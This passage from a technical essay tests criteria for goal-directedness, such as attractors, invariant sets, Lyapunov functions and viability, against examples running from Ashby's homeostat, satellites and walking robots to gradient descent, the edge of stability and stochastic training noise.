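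Each unit also has a stepping switch that can take over some of these settings. Each switch has 25 positions, so four switches offer 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. Ashby took the values for the positions from a published table of random numbers. When a magnet turns about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay moves that unit's switch from one position to the next until the magnet comes back. No part of the machine calculates which position would bring the magnet back. Ashby called this arrangement ultrastability.

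In the simplest trial, one unit acted on itself. The operator reversed its connection, so the current that had corrected deviations now increased them, and the magnet moved to its limit. The first new switch position happened to bring the magnet back. After a second reversal, three positions failed and the fourth worked.

Ashby then joined two units, and the operator reversed the effect of the first on the second. The switch stopped at a setting that reversed the effect of the second on the first, which cancelled the change. In another trial, the operator tied two magnets together with a light glass fibre, which nobody had thought of when the machine was built. The system became unstable, then stabilized when the switches reached a combination that worked. When the operator removed the fibre, the system became unstable again, because the new settings worked only with the fibre in place.

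Ashby compares the homeostat with an automatic pilot. If an ordinary automatic pilot is connected to the ailerons backwards, it makes every roll worse until the plane overturns. A homeostat would also make the roll worse at first, but once the roll reached a limit, it would change its own connections until it found a set that levelled the plane, provided the plane survived the failed attempts. Unlike Bedau's pendulums, the homeostat switches to another way of returning to the centre when one fails, though it picks the new one at random.

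During such a search, the magnets' deviation from the centre grows again with every setting that fails, so it does not fall steadily. If the search always ends, the time left until the last switch stops moving is still a Lyapunov function, because it does fall steadily. But nobody could use it as a criterion stated in advance, because finding its value means running the machine or working out everything the machine will do.

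The relay closes only when a magnet swings more than 45 degrees from center. If some setting made the magnets swing forever between 30 degrees either side of center, no relay would close, and the machine would keep that setting just as it would keep one that brought the magnets to rest. Ashby later wrote that the homeostat, in a sense, "does nothing more than run to a state of equilibrium". That fits his recordings, but the 45-degree limit alone ensures only that the magnets stay within range, not that they come to rest.

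A later edition of *Design for a Brain* makes the general claim that every isolated system with a fixed rule moves towards states of equilibrium, wherever it starts. Cosma Shalizi, in the online notebook *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, considers this an overstatement and would replace "equilibrium" with "attractor" in a modern version of the book. "Attractor" covers the thermostat, whose attractor is a cycle, but the general claim is still false for Shalizi's counterexample, chaotic Hamiltonian systems. These are frictionless mechanical systems that can wander over essentially all the states open to them, so they have no smaller set of states to settle into and therefore no attractor.

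The looser condition that Bedau attributes to the cybernetic tradition, that systems "oscillate around their goals or approach them asymptotically", admits the heated room. But it also admits a frictionless pendulum, which swings around its lowest point forever. A criterion that mentions only oscillation doesn't distinguish the two. The room's temperature returns to a two-degree swing after any disturbance the thermostat can correct, whereas the pendulum's swing stays as wide as the last push made it.

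### Why staying inside is not enough

The most lenient way to treat a goal as a range is to require only an invariant set, which is a set of states the system never leaves once inside. Filan's capped bottle has one, since the water stays in the bottle. Filan used the example to object to definitions of optimization based on how few outcomes remain possible, because the cap leaves the water far fewer arrangements than it would have if each molecule could be inside or outside.

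Flint answers in *The ground of optimization* that the water merely stays where it was, just as the molecules of a rock on a beach stay bound together. The heated room, however, returns to its set range from 15 degrees.

Choosing a smaller or larger set does not help. A smaller bottle confines the water to fewer arrangements but still draws no water in. A larger set only makes the condition easier to meet. Even a room with a broken thermostat stays between −50 and 100 degrees.

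The criterion must therefore also require that states outside the set lead into it, and that the set be small compared with its basin of attraction. The second condition matters because a system can be drawn into a set that excludes hardly anything. Flint's example is the universe, which tends towards maximum disorder. Nearly all possible arrangements of its matter are already at or close to maximum disorder, so the set takes up almost the whole basin, and Flint counts the universe as an extremely weak optimizing system at best.

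How small a set is depends on how one measures it. If the thermostat works at any room temperature from −10 to 50, its band takes up 2 degrees out of 60. The equations alone would allow any temperature, and even the useless band from 10 to 30 is negligible compared with an infinite basin. The comparison is informative only if the basin is limited to states that could occur.

With both additions, the invariant-set criterion becomes the attractor criterion. It now excludes the bottle, but it includes the marble and the unheated room.

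### Staying alive as the goal

Some recent accounts try to exclude these cases by specifying what the range is for. *A Matter of Time* argues that returning to an attractor is too weak a condition for agency, because a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurrent behaviour. The thermostat and the cell differ in where their standard of success comes from. A designer decided what the thermostat measures and which temperatures count as right. A cell produces the structures that keep it going and ceases to exist if it stops, so some states are better for it than others, regardless of what anyone thinks. The paper's account of goal-directedness, which rests on viability, excludes both goals assigned from outside and mere relaxation to equilibrium, so neither the thermostat nor the marble has a goal of its own. The paper does allow, however, that xenobots, which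 are small synthetic machines made of living cells, may show goal-directedness if they hold a collective shape or a behavioural attractor under disturbance.

Barandiaran and Rama give a different reason for bringing in survival. If a goal is simply an attractor, then whatever state a system ends up in was its goal, and it can never fail. Since every organism ends up dead, the primary goal of a living thing would be to die. They avoid this by arranging goals in levels, with self-maintenance at the top. For example, someone at a party looks for a glass to have a drink, and has the drink as part of maintaining a way of life. When all the means to one goal fail, that counts as a failure with respect to the goal above it, and the person has to try something else at that level.

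Their argument about death also shows that the range of viable states fits the criteria poorly. Death passes the attractor test, because every living state eventually leads to it and no dead state leads back to life. Unlike the thermostat's band, the viable range fails the invariant-set test, because every organism eventually leaves it. It also doesn't attract states from outside, because the dead do not recover.

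A time limit deals with the first failure. Because all optimizing systems eventually run down, Flint suggests requiring them to head for their targets only until a stated time.

Handling the second failure requires two ranges, one inside the other, as Ashby's figures for blood glucose show. If glucose falls below about 0.06 per cent, the tissues starve. Before that, at about 0.07 per cent, the adrenal glands secrete adrenaline, which makes the liver release glucose and brings the level back up. The normal range is the attractor, and the wider range that the animal can survive is its basin.

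Having two ranges also helps with an objection from Di Paolo (2006). In the lecture slides *A framework for adaptive behaviour*, he asks how an essential variable can leave its limits without killing the animal, and in what sense it is essential if it can. Ashby would reply that behaviour starts to change when the variable reaches an inner limit, before it reaches the fatal one. This reply doesn't explain what sets the inner limit, which need not have anything to do with survival.

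Di Paolo describes robots that were evolved in a computer to steer towards a light and keep their internal activity steady. Each artificial neuron changed its connections whenever its activity was too high or too low. When Di Paolo swapped the left and right sensors, the robots became unstable and their connections began to change, and eventually they steered towards the light again. An observer would have said that the goal was the light, but the connections changed when neural activity went outside its range.

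Survival is not always an organism's highest goal. Ashby set aside behaviour that serves the species rather than the individual, and offered his criterion mainly for simpler creatures. But Mayr's example of a goal was the salmon's home stream, and Pacific salmon die soon after they spawn there. A salmon that stayed at sea might keep its essential variables within their limits for longer, but it would never reach the stream.

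## A satellite, a walking gait and a pursuit: when the goal would be a motion

A thermostat still works if the temperature stays constant between 19 and 21 degrees, but a heart or a pair of walking legs fails if it stops moving. If such a process has a goal, the goal must be the motion itself or something that only the motion brings about. Whether the attractor criterion allows for such a goal depends on the kind of cycle.

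### Two systems on the same circle

Describe a point in the plane by its distance r from the origin and its angle θ, and let it go round at a constant rate, dθ/dt = 1. Suppose that its distance follows the rule

dr/dt = r(1 − r²).

The distance grows when r is between 0 and 1 and shrinks when r is above 1, so the point spirals towards the circle of radius 1 from either side. A point that starts at radius 0.5 reaches 0.84 after one unit of time and 0.97 after two. By the end of its first lap, it is within about five millionths of the circle. Only a point that starts exactly at the origin stays still.

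For a Lyapunov function take V = (r² − 1)². Then

dV/dt = 4r(r² − 1) · dr/dt = −4r²(r² − 1)²,

which is zero on the circle and at the origin and negative everywhere else. V also has its lowest value on the circle. The circle as a whole is therefore an attractor, and its basin is the whole plane except the origin. This is a limit cycle.

If the rule for the distance is instead dr/dt = 0, every circle is a neutral cycle. A push from radius 1 to radius 1.3 raises V from 0 to 0.48, where it stays.

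A point that starts at radius 1 moves exactly the same way under both rules, so nobody could tell the two systems apart by watching that point unless something disturbed it.

Gan, Wang and Ao (2019), in *A puzzle on the existence of Lyapunov functions for Limit cycle system*, give a Lyapunov function for the same limit cycle, equal to V/4 − 1/4. Several textbooks say that a system with a closed orbit cannot have a Lyapunov function, but Gan, Wang and Ao point out that this applies to functions for a fixed point. Ge and Qian (2010), in *Landscapes of Non-gradient Dynamics Without Detailed Balance*, show that a function that never rises must be constant along the loop, because each lap brings it back to its old value. A definition that requires a fall everywhere except at one point therefore rules out cycles, but one that requires a fall everywhere off the loop allows limit cycles.

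The definition can be too loose. Gan and colleagues require only that the function never rises and has a lower bound. A constant function meets both conditions for any system, including one with neutral cycles. Requiring the function to strictly decrease away from the loop distinguishes a system with an attracting loop from one with neutral cycles.

### Staying on the loop without going round it

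Even a limit cycle corrects only some disturbances. Two points on the circle that are a quarter of a lap apart stay that far apart, so a push along the circle permanently shifts the timing, or phase. Tedrake (2024) distinguishes two kinds of stability in the MIT course notes *Underactuated Robotics*. A motion is stable in time if a disturbed system returns to where it would have been at that moment. A limit cycle has only orbital stability, which means that a disturbed system's distance to the nearest point of the loop shrinks to zero.

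V measures only how far the point is from the circle, so it doesn't show whether the point keeps moving once it gets there. Keep the rule dr/dt = r(1 − r²), but let the rate of rotation vary as in an example of Ge and Qian's:

dθ/dt = f − sin θ.

V falls exactly as before, whatever the value of f. With f = 1.01, the point circles forever, turning at a rate of 0.01 at 90 degrees, where it is slowest, and 2.01 on the opposite side. It spends 73 per cent of its time in the tenth of the circle centred on 90 degrees. With f = 0.99, the point stops at 82 degrees, close to where it spends most of its time when f = 1.01.

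Some walking robots can also stay on a loop without going round it. Tedrake describes controllers that correct deviations from the walking cycle but not progress along it. If someone holds such a robot still with a hand, the controller keeps it on the cycle, but it goes nowhere. Some of these robots will step backwards through the same cycle when pushed. The distance from the cycle stays zero in both cases, so if the goal is to walk, a Lyapunov function for the cycle has to be combined with a condition on progress.

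### The satellite and the frictionless pendulum

*The ground of optimization* gives two incompatible accounts of a satellite in orbit. Flint first says that it is not an optimizing system, because a disturbance puts it into a different orbit and nothing brings it back. Later, when comparing the definition with dynamical systems theory, Flint describes a limit cycle as a system that stably loops through a set of target states, "such as a satellite in orbit".

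Flint's earlier verdict is correct for a satellite that only the Earth's gravity acts on. If a push along its path adds 10 metres per second to the speed of a satellite circling at a height of 400 kilometres, its new orbit is an ellipse that rises about 35 kilometres higher on the far side and takes about 22 seconds longer. The satellite passes the place where it was pushed on every lap but never returns to its old circle, and after a hundred laps it is more than half an hour behind where it would have been. The original orbit was a neutral cycle, as are the closed orbits of an undamped pendulum. Tedrake (2009) notes that people don't usually call the pendulum's orbits limit cycles.

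Enlarging the target to include every closed orbit does not make it an attractor. A satellite moving fast enough to escape the Earth does not return to any of these orbits, so the set attracts nothing from outside, like the inside of the capped bottle. But many real satellites carry thrusters, and if a controller fires them whenever the satellite drifts, a narrow band around the intended orbit can be an attractor for the satellite and controller together. Flint's two statements could therefore both be true if one describes a satellite without such a controller and the other a satellite with one.

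Bedau makes a related mistake. He counts the constant swinging of a frictionless pendulum as an equilibrium state, and says that equilibrium systems are persistent and plastic with respect to such states. But a frictionless pendulum doesn't return to its old swing after a push, so it is not persistent with respect to that swing. It is not plastic either, because a different start leads to a different swing.

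Bedau's argument still holds, because the marble and the damped pendulum do return to their resting places. A clock would have been a better cyclic example. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Attractors* explains that a pendulum powered by a spring converges on the same swing from different starting positions, because one influence amplifies small differences while another damps them. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow argued that a clock has no purpose of its own, because its movement leads to no final condition. Their reason fails if a limit cycle can serve as the final condition.

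The equilibrium problem therefore arises for cycles as well. The rimless wheel, which Tedrake uses as a simple model of walking, is the cyclic counterpart of the marble. It is a hub with spokes for legs, and it rolls down a ramp by tipping from one spoke to the next. The descent adds speed and each impact takes some away. For a wheel with eight spokes a metre long, on a ramp of 8.6 degrees, Tedrake's equations give a simple rule. If ω is the wheel's turning speed in radians per second just after an impact, then

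(next ω)² = ½(ω² + 2.24).

Each step therefore halves the gap between ω² and 2.24. A wheel that starts at 3 slows to 2.37, 1.98 and 1.76 over its next three steps, while one that starts at 1 speeds up to 1.27, 1.39 and 1.44. Both approach 1.50. A wheel that starts forwards at less than about 0.76 can't get over its front spoke and rocks to a standstill.

A two-legged walking machine built by Steve Collins and Andy Ruina goes down a slight slope in the same way, without motors or a controller, and its gait is a stable limit cycle. It would be odd to say that the wheel or the machine was trying to keep up its pace. Both also draw energy continuously from their descent, so Heylighen's requirement that a goal be far from equilibrium, which excludes the marble, doesn't exclude them.

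### Gaits, an arm and gliding patterns

Human walking is a more plausible case of a motion as a goal. Hogan and Sternad propose that the nervous system builds movements out of a few simple patterns, each an attractor, and that sustained oscillation is one of them. Oscillators with a limit cycle can lock on to an outside rhythm close to their own. Hogan and Sternad report an experiment by Ahn and Hogan in which people walked on a treadmill at their preferred pace while a device applied regular pulses of torque to the ankle. The gait of 18 of the 19 walkers shifted to match the pulses, but only when the pulses were close to the walker's preferred rhythm. The gait settled into a timing in which the pulses helped push the walker forwards, wherever in the stride they began.

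A distracting task did not change the result, which suggests that the walkers were not deliberately keeping time. But the locking took many tens of strides, so the attraction may be weak. In other experiments, a brief disturbance to the leg caused a lasting change in the phase of the walking rhythm, as expected of a limit cycle.

None of this shows that the gait is the walker's goal. People usually walk to get somewhere, and only their posture repeats, since their position along the road keeps changing. The path of the foot is a better candidate for a goal within walking. Hogan and Sternad describe patients with spinal cord injuries who recovered after treadmill training. The patients' feet followed nearly the normal path, although their joints moved in a very different combination. This is an example of what Nagel called plasticity, reaching the same result in a different way.

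A simulated robot arm comes closer to having a motion as its whole task. Koglin, Sándor and Gros (2019), in *When the goal is to generate a series of activities*, begin by observing that an animal has to forage, watch for predators, rest and socialise, but cannot do all of these at once. An animal that settled permanently into one of them would fail. Their arm has two joints and moves in a plane among three slowly drifting objects. Its task is to reach an object, follow it for a while, and then leave to find another.

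The arm moves as if on a landscape with a dip at each object. It loses energy away from the objects, as the marble does through friction, so it settles into a dip. If it stays there long enough, the friction changes sign and adds energy until the arm escapes. The friction then returns to normal, and the arm moves on to the next object without any part of the program choosing it.

With one stationary object, the arm settles into a limit cycle of approaching and leaving it. With three moving objects, it visits them in an irregular order, but the long-run statistics, such as how often the arm is at a given distance from an object, are stable. Koglin and colleagues propose this stability as a general principle for agents with several needs. This is a version of the average criterion and has the same weakness. The arm responds to all three objects in the same way, so over a long run it would be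 near each equally often even if nothing in it worked to balance its visits.

The rate at which the arm switched between objects is a more direct test, and it was low. In three versions of the friction rule, the arm spent 44, 69 and 44 per cent of its time following an object. After leaving an object, it usually came back to the same one, and approached a different one next only 17, 7 and 14 per cent of the time.

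In the Lenia study, the attractor is a pattern that glides. Cool and colleagues tested each of four patterns in each of ten environments with blanked-out regions. They started the pattern from the centre in each of 360 directions and ran it for up to 2,000 steps. Each cell in Lenia normally changes according to a weighted average of the cells around it. Near a blank region, the average left out the blanked-out cells and gave the others more weight. One pattern, Orbium, survived longest on average. It moved straight until its cells' neighbourhoods overlapped a blank region, then turned away, more sharply as it got closer. The least robust pattern, S1s, usually died on contact.

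A small blank patch under the right side of a pattern's body made the pattern turn left, and a patch under the left side made it turn right. The pattern made large turns only when it took a long time to recover and became badly distorted in the process. The patch positions that caused these large turns were next to the positions where a patch was fatal.

Cool and colleagues call the recovery of shape without heading "partial equifinality". After a push, a pattern returns to its shape, as a system returns to a limit cycle, but any change in its heading remains, as a change in a satellite's orbit does. Flint was unsure whether dynamical systems theory covers attraction along only some of a system's dimensions, and a reviewer of the essay replied that such attractors are completely standard. The lack of attraction in heading is useful here, since a pattern that regained its old heading would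 fly back towards the blank region. But being free to change heading isn't sufficient, since S1s was just as free and rarely turned before it died.

Cool and colleagues judged recovery using profiles that list the values of a pattern's active cells from highest to lowest. Two different shapes with the same values would therefore count as one. They accept this limitation and report that the measure still reliably separates an intact pattern from one that has died, exploded or turned into something else.

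They praise Heylighen's account for basing goal-directedness on mathematics instead of intuition, but object that it covers only systems far from equilibrium. Lenia has no obvious quantity that corresponds to energy, so this restriction would exclude its patterns however rich their behaviour. They suggest a single scale, based on the geometry of attractors and basins, that would also include the ball in a bowl. Anyone building such a scale would have to choose what to measure, as with the scales for comparing marbles.

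### Pursuit and the choice of variables

A pursuer may never settle or repeat itself. Principia Cybernetica Web gives the example of a heat-seeking missile chasing a plane. If the goal is to keep a certain distance from a moving target, the pursuer has to change constantly to maintain it.

Suppose that a target runs along a straight road at 2 metres per second. Let x be the pursuer's position, s the target's, and e = x − s the error. The pursuer moves towards the target at half a metre per second for every metre between them, so dx/dt = −0.5e. Its position increases without limit and has no attractor. The error, however, follows

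de/dt = −0.5e − 2,

which comes to rest at e = −4. From any start, the pursuer ends up 4 metres behind the target, moving at the target's speed. The same motion fails the attractor criterion in terms of position and passes it in terms of error.

The distance to the target need not fall during the pursuit. If the pursuer starts level with the target, the distance grows from zero to 4 metres, so the fixed-function criterion fails for e². The function that always falls is (e + 4)², but using it to identify the goal would imply that the goal is to be 4 metres behind the target. Anyone who built the pursuer to catch the target would reject that conclusion. If the pursuer also adds the target's velocity to its own, so that dx/dt = 2 − 0.5e, the error goes to zero and e² falls throughout.

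Unlike a limit cycle, pursuit can restore timing. If the target runs round a circular track, a pursuer that is pushed eventually gets back to where it would have been without the push, because the target's position sets the schedule. Tedrake distinguishes controllers that only hold a robot to a planned path from controllers that also speed it up or slow it down to keep to the planned timing. Staying on the path is less demanding, and some machines can do that but cannot also keep to the schedule. Following a path and following it on schedule are therefore different goals, with different errors.

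Choosing variables freely can make the test too easy. If we measure a satellite's error from its current orbit, the error is zero before and after every push. The reference has to be something that the pursuer's own state does not determine, such as the target's position. Even then, a shrinking error doesn't prove pursuit. Two cups of coffee in a room at 20 degrees approach the same temperature, though neither follows the other. If somebody keeps one cup at 60 degrees on a hot plate, the other still cools to 20, whereas a pursuer would change course when its target did.

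The error-based test can also miss a real pursuit. A missile that is slower than the plane ahead may turn whenever the plane turns, but the distance between them keeps growing and the error has no attractor. As with Tugby's cat at the mousehole, a test for convergence detects no goal because the pursuer fails.

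## Gradient descent on a fixed loss

An observer has to work out which error should shrink to tell what a pursuer is after, but the person training a neural network specifies that quantity in advance. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A function called the loss scores each setting of the weights, with lower scores for smaller errors on the training examples. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. An idealised version of gradient descent meets the fixed-function criterion exactly.

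### The loss as a Lyapunov function

Let w stand for the weights, L(w) for the loss and ∇L for its gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight. With infinitely small steps, gradient descent becomes gradient flow:

dw/dt = −∇L(w).

By the chain rule, the loss then changes at the rate

dL/dt = ∇L · dw/dt = −‖∇L‖²,

where ‖∇L‖ is the length of the gradient. This is negative everywhere except at stationary points, where every slope is zero. Nobody has to search for a Lyapunov function, because the stated loss is one.

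A falling loss doesn't determine where the weights end up. They may stop at a local minimum where the loss is far above its lowest value, and many settings may be equally good. For example, with two weights a and b and the loss (ab − 1)², every pair with ab = 1 has zero loss. Gradient flow returns the weights to this curve after a small push off it, but after a push along it they stay where they are. Similarly, a limit cycle corrects distance from the loop but not timing.

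Flint's square-root program in *The ground of optimization* takes finite steps, but they are small enough for the loss to fall over a wide range. The loss is (x² − 2)² and the step size is 0.001, so each estimate x leads to

next x = x(1.008 − 0.004x²).

Suppose the estimate has settled at 1.414 and someone overwrites it with 10. The next three estimates are 6.08, 5.23 and 4.70, and the first step cuts the loss from 9,604 to 1,223. Close to the answer, each step removes 1.6 per cent of the remaining error. Any positive number up to about 15.8 leads back to the square root of two. From 20, the first step jumps across zero to −11.8, and the program ends at minus the square root of two.

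If someone instead changes the step size from 0.001 to 0.13, the estimate ends up alternating between 1.25 and 1.53 for as long as the program runs.

### Steps of finite size

A simpler loss shows why. Let L = kw²/2, where k is the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. With step size η,

next w = w − ηkw = (1 − ηk)w.

Each step multiplies the loss by (1 − ηk)², so the loss falls only if η is below 2/k. At exactly 2/k, the weight flips between w and −w forever and the loss stays constant. This cycle is neutral because each starting weight has its own pair of values. Above 2/k, the weight overshoots further each time and diverges. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur et al., 2021) illustrates this limit with a loss that has curvature 20 in one direction and 1 in another. With η = 0.09, both directions converge. With η = 0.11,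 the error in the steep direction grows by a fifth at every step, although the other direction still converges.

In the square-root program, the curvature at the answer is 16, so the limit on the step size is 0.125, and 0.13 is just above it. The estimate doesn't diverge, because the curvature of this loss varies. Nearby estimates end up alternating between 1.25 and 1.53, so this pair is the counterpart of a limit cycle for a process that moves in steps. *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives a two-variable example with the loss 100 sin θ₁ sin θ₂. Gradient descent settles at a point when the step size is 0.01, but keeps moving among a few points when it is 0.04. With the larger step size, the loss never settles, although its average over time does.

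One could write a Lyapunov function for the pair 1.25 and 1.53, but it would imply that the program's goal is to alternate between two wrong answers. The program is more like the light-chasing machine of Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, which overcorrects and misses. The stated loss still determines every step, and the same rule finds the root with smaller steps.

With some training methods, smaller steps do not guarantee convergence to a minimum. Muon, a recent method, normalises its updates, so they need not shrink as the weights approach a minimum. In the simplest case, a single weight moves by a fixed length δ at every step. If the minimum is at zero, a weight at δ/2 jumps to −δ/2 and back forever. *Last-Iterate Stationarity of Muon with Finitely Many Newton-Schulz Iterations* (2026) proves that such a two-step cycle can occur at any constant step size, even with momentum. A small constant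 in the normalisation prevents this, because the updates then shrink to zero with the gradient. Even without the constant, a single weight with fixed steps ends up within δ of the minimum from any start, and shorter steps bring it closer, just as a heated room ends up within its thermostat's range.

Some losses have no point that gradient descent can reach and settle at. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which make the output depend on the direction of certain weights but not on their size. People often add weight decay, a penalty on the size of the weights. Shrinking those weights by 1 per cent then lowers the penalty without changing the output, so the loss can always be reduced further. *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* (2022) proves that such a loss has no stationary point unless those weights are zero, where the normalisation is undefined. Engineers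 usually add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. This creates stationary points, but the loss curves so sharply there that gradient descent with ordinary step sizes can't stay at them.

### Momentum

Many training methods use momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. In continuous time, with v for the velocity of the weights and c for friction,

dw/dt = v and dv/dt = −∇L(w) − cv.

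These are the marble's equations with the loss in place of the height of the bowl. The loss can now rise, because moving weights can coast uphill. But friction drains the sum of the loss and the kinetic energy, E = L + ‖v‖²/2, just as it drains the marble's energy:

dE/dt = −c‖v‖².

With L = w²/2 and c = 0.2, a weight released at w = 1 passes through the minimum and reaches about w = −0.73. The loss falls from 0.5 to zero and then rises to about 0.27, while E never rises.

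So the loss fails the fixed-function criterion and E passes it, but they don't represent competing goals, because E is lowest exactly where the loss is lowest and the weights are still. Anyone who knows the rule can also write E down in advance. Momentum can change which minimum the weights reach, since fast-moving weights may move past a local minimum where gradient flow would have settled.

Finite steps again limit the curvature at which descent is stable. Cohen and colleagues show that ordinary (Polyak) momentum raises this limit from 2/η to (2 + 2β)/η, where β is the share of each step that carries over to the next. With β = 0.9, the limit rises to 3.8/η. Nesterov's variant with the same β lowers it from 2/η to about 1.36/η.

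### The edge of stability

Cohen and colleagues found that training raises the curvature until it reaches the limit for the chosen step size, so a step size that starts below the limit doesn't stay below it. They used full-batch gradient descent, which computes each gradient from all the training examples, and tracked the sharpness, which is the largest curvature in any direction.

In one experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 200 units learned to classify 5,000 small photographs. The step size was 0.01, so the limit on sharpness was 200. Once the sharpness reached 200, the weights began to swing back and forth along the direction of greatest curvature, and after about 215 steps the loss shot up. But training didn't diverge, because the sharpness then hovered around 200 and the loss fell over the long run despite many short rises. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of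 stability. Very small steps avoid it but slow training. In one comparison, training took 3,700 steps instead of 1,000.

An example with two weights, x and y, shows why the swings don't grow forever. Let the loss be yx²/2 − cy, where c is now a small positive constant. The curvature in the x direction is y, and each step changes y by η(c − x²/2). While x is small, this change is positive, so y rises past 2/η and x begins to swing from side to side by growing amounts. When x² exceeds 2c, the steps lower y again and the swings die down. The swings therefore regulate the curvature much as a thermostat regulates temperature.

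Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, average over the swings instead of following them. They derive an equation, the central flow, for the time-averaged weights. With swings in one direction only, S for the sharpness and time measured in steps, it is

dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S).

Here σ² is the mean square of the swings. They set it to the one value that keeps the sharpness at 2/η, which in the two-weight example is 2c. The effect is to remove from the gradient the part that would raise the sharpness. If φ is the angle between ∇L and ∇S, then

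dL/dt = −η‖∇L‖² sin²φ.

This rate is never positive, so the loss at the averaged weights never rises. It also never falls faster than under gradient flow, where the rate is −η‖∇L‖². Cohen and colleagues prove both facts for any number of swinging directions. The actual weights bounce between the walls of a valley while their average moves along its floor, so their loss is higher, by σ²/η on average. The proof does not rule out this higher loss rising while the swings grow.

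The proof applies to the central flow, which Cohen and colleagues derived by informal reasoning, so the evidence connecting it to real training comes from experiments. They ran gradient descent and the central flow from the same starting weights on six kinds of network, three for images and three for sequences, each with two losses. The two paths generally stayed close, much closer than gradient descent stayed to gradient flow. The central flow also predicted the smoothed loss curve and the size of the swings. It was less accurate with larger steps, after large spikes and in networks with non-smooth parts. The networks were small because computing the flow takes a lot of computation.

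*The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) derives the central flow as the formal limit of gradient descent in a particular regime. *Edge Flow* (2026) uses a separate equation for the size of the swings and reproduces the overshoot of the sharpness when training first reaches the edge of stability, which the central flow smooths away.

At the edge, gradient descent still minimizes the stated loss, but only among weights whose sharpness is at most 2/η, so the step size η helps determine the target. *Rod Flow* (2026), another model that tracks the swings, uses the loss √(1 + x²y²) as a test case. Every point on either axis is a minimum with a loss of 1, and the sharpness at distance a from the origin is a². With a step size of 0.5, the sharpness limit is 4, so gradient descent can settle only at minima within 2 of the origin, and it bounces across the valley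 until it reaches one. Gradient flow stops at whatever minimum it reaches. Because the loss is the same at every minimum, it can't explain why the two methods can settle at different ones.

The loss can also stop oscillating. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) construct a simple function on which the loss oscillates but gradient descent still converges to a point with sharpness just below 2/η.

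The result that the loss falls along the averaged path applies to plain gradient descent and may not hold for other methods. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) derives central flows for momentum, which the 2024 theory didn't cover. It also shows that rod flow moves down a single function in some variables and up it in others, as happens when two networks train on opposed losses, so the function need not fall along the path.

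Scalar RMSProp, which divides its step size by a running average of the gradient's size, has a central flow that matches experiments well. But Cohen and colleagues point out that this flow is not a gradient flow and doesn't immediately suggest a function that decreases along it. They also tested a version without the part that reduces sharpness. It lowered the loss faster at first but more slowly in the long run, because it entered sharper regions where only small steps are stable. Each step of the full method depends only on current and past gradients, although its slower start could look like planning.

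### Noise from small batches

Computing the gradient from all the examples takes a lot of computation, so most training uses stochastic gradient descent, which estimates it from a small random batch at each step. If the estimates still vary at a minimum, they will eventually move the weights to a point with higher loss, so no function that is lowest at that minimum can decrease along every path.

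Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, look for a function other than the loss that falls during training. They consider the distribution of weights across many copies of the same training run, each with different random batches. They model the batches as continuous noise and assume that this distribution approaches a unique steady one. They then prove that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between the current distribution and the steady one, falls until it reaches zero.

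They then define a potential Φ that is low where the steady distribution is dense. Φ equals the loss only if the noise is equally strong in every direction and at all weights. Nearly all the noise in their image-recognition networks lay in 0.3 to 2 per cent of the possible directions, so this condition was far from met.

One weight shows how noise can separate Φ from the loss. Let the loss be w²/2 and let the noise be stronger on the right of the minimum than on the left:

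dw = −w dt + √(2T(1 + w)) dB,

where dB is a random push and T corresponds to the step size divided by twice the batch size. The time average of w is zero, the minimum of the loss. But the weight is most likely to be near −T, because it lingers where the noise is weaker. The average criterion picks out the stated loss, and the most likely state picks out Φ.

There is little reason to think that the process pursues Φ instead of the loss. Chaudhari and Soatto define Φ by where the weights end up, so Φ can't independently explain why they end up there. The falling mismatch is also weak evidence, because the same quantity never rises for any memoryless random process with a steady distribution. For example, repeatedly shuffling a pack of cards brings the possible orders closer to equally likely, but nobody thinks that shuffling has this as its goal.

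Uneven noise also adds a steady circulation to the weights' motion. Chaudhari and Soatto call the resulting loops limit cycles, but the circulation follows surfaces on which Φ is constant, and nothing draws the weights from one surface to another. In this report's terms, these would be neutral cycles. With more than two weights, the assumptions ensure recurrence but not closed loops.

Chaudhari and Soatto's main test for loops was a run of 100,000 epochs, or passes through the data, on images of digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels. After discarding the first 1,000 epochs, they found slow fluctuations in the weights, with correlations that persisted over very long delays. These correlations show that the weights did more than jitter at random, but slow drift along nearly flat directions would also produce them, and the gradient was still shrinking, by about a factor of three over the run. Chaudhari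 and Soatto also give a two-variable example in which the state circles a saddle point, but the force in it is not the gradient of any loss. Because the noise in the example is uniform, their theorem implies that a force that was the gradient of a loss would produce no circulation. The updates of some reinforcement-learning methods are also not the gradient of any loss.

Zhang and colleagues give better evidence that weights keep moving at practical scale. They trained the image classifier ResNet101 on the large ImageNet dataset, cutting the step size tenfold every 30 epochs. Between cuts, the loss levelled off but the length of the full gradient stayed roughly the same. When they instead held the step size at 0.01 for 300 epochs, they saw no clear progress after about epoch 50, but the gradient still did not approach zero.

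Sampling error doesn't explain why the gradient stayed above zero. As the sample used to measure the gradient grew to about 160,000 images, its estimated length fell from 2.68 but levelled off near 0.70. Transformer-XL, a language model, behaved the same way. On the smaller CIFAR-10 collection, which the network could fit almost perfectly, the gradient did go to zero.

*Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) reports that the gradient hardly shrank in ImageNet training or in training the language model GPT-2, although both were still making progress. On ImageNet it even grew. The loss can therefore keep falling while the gradient stays large. The weights can also keep moving after the loss has leveled off.

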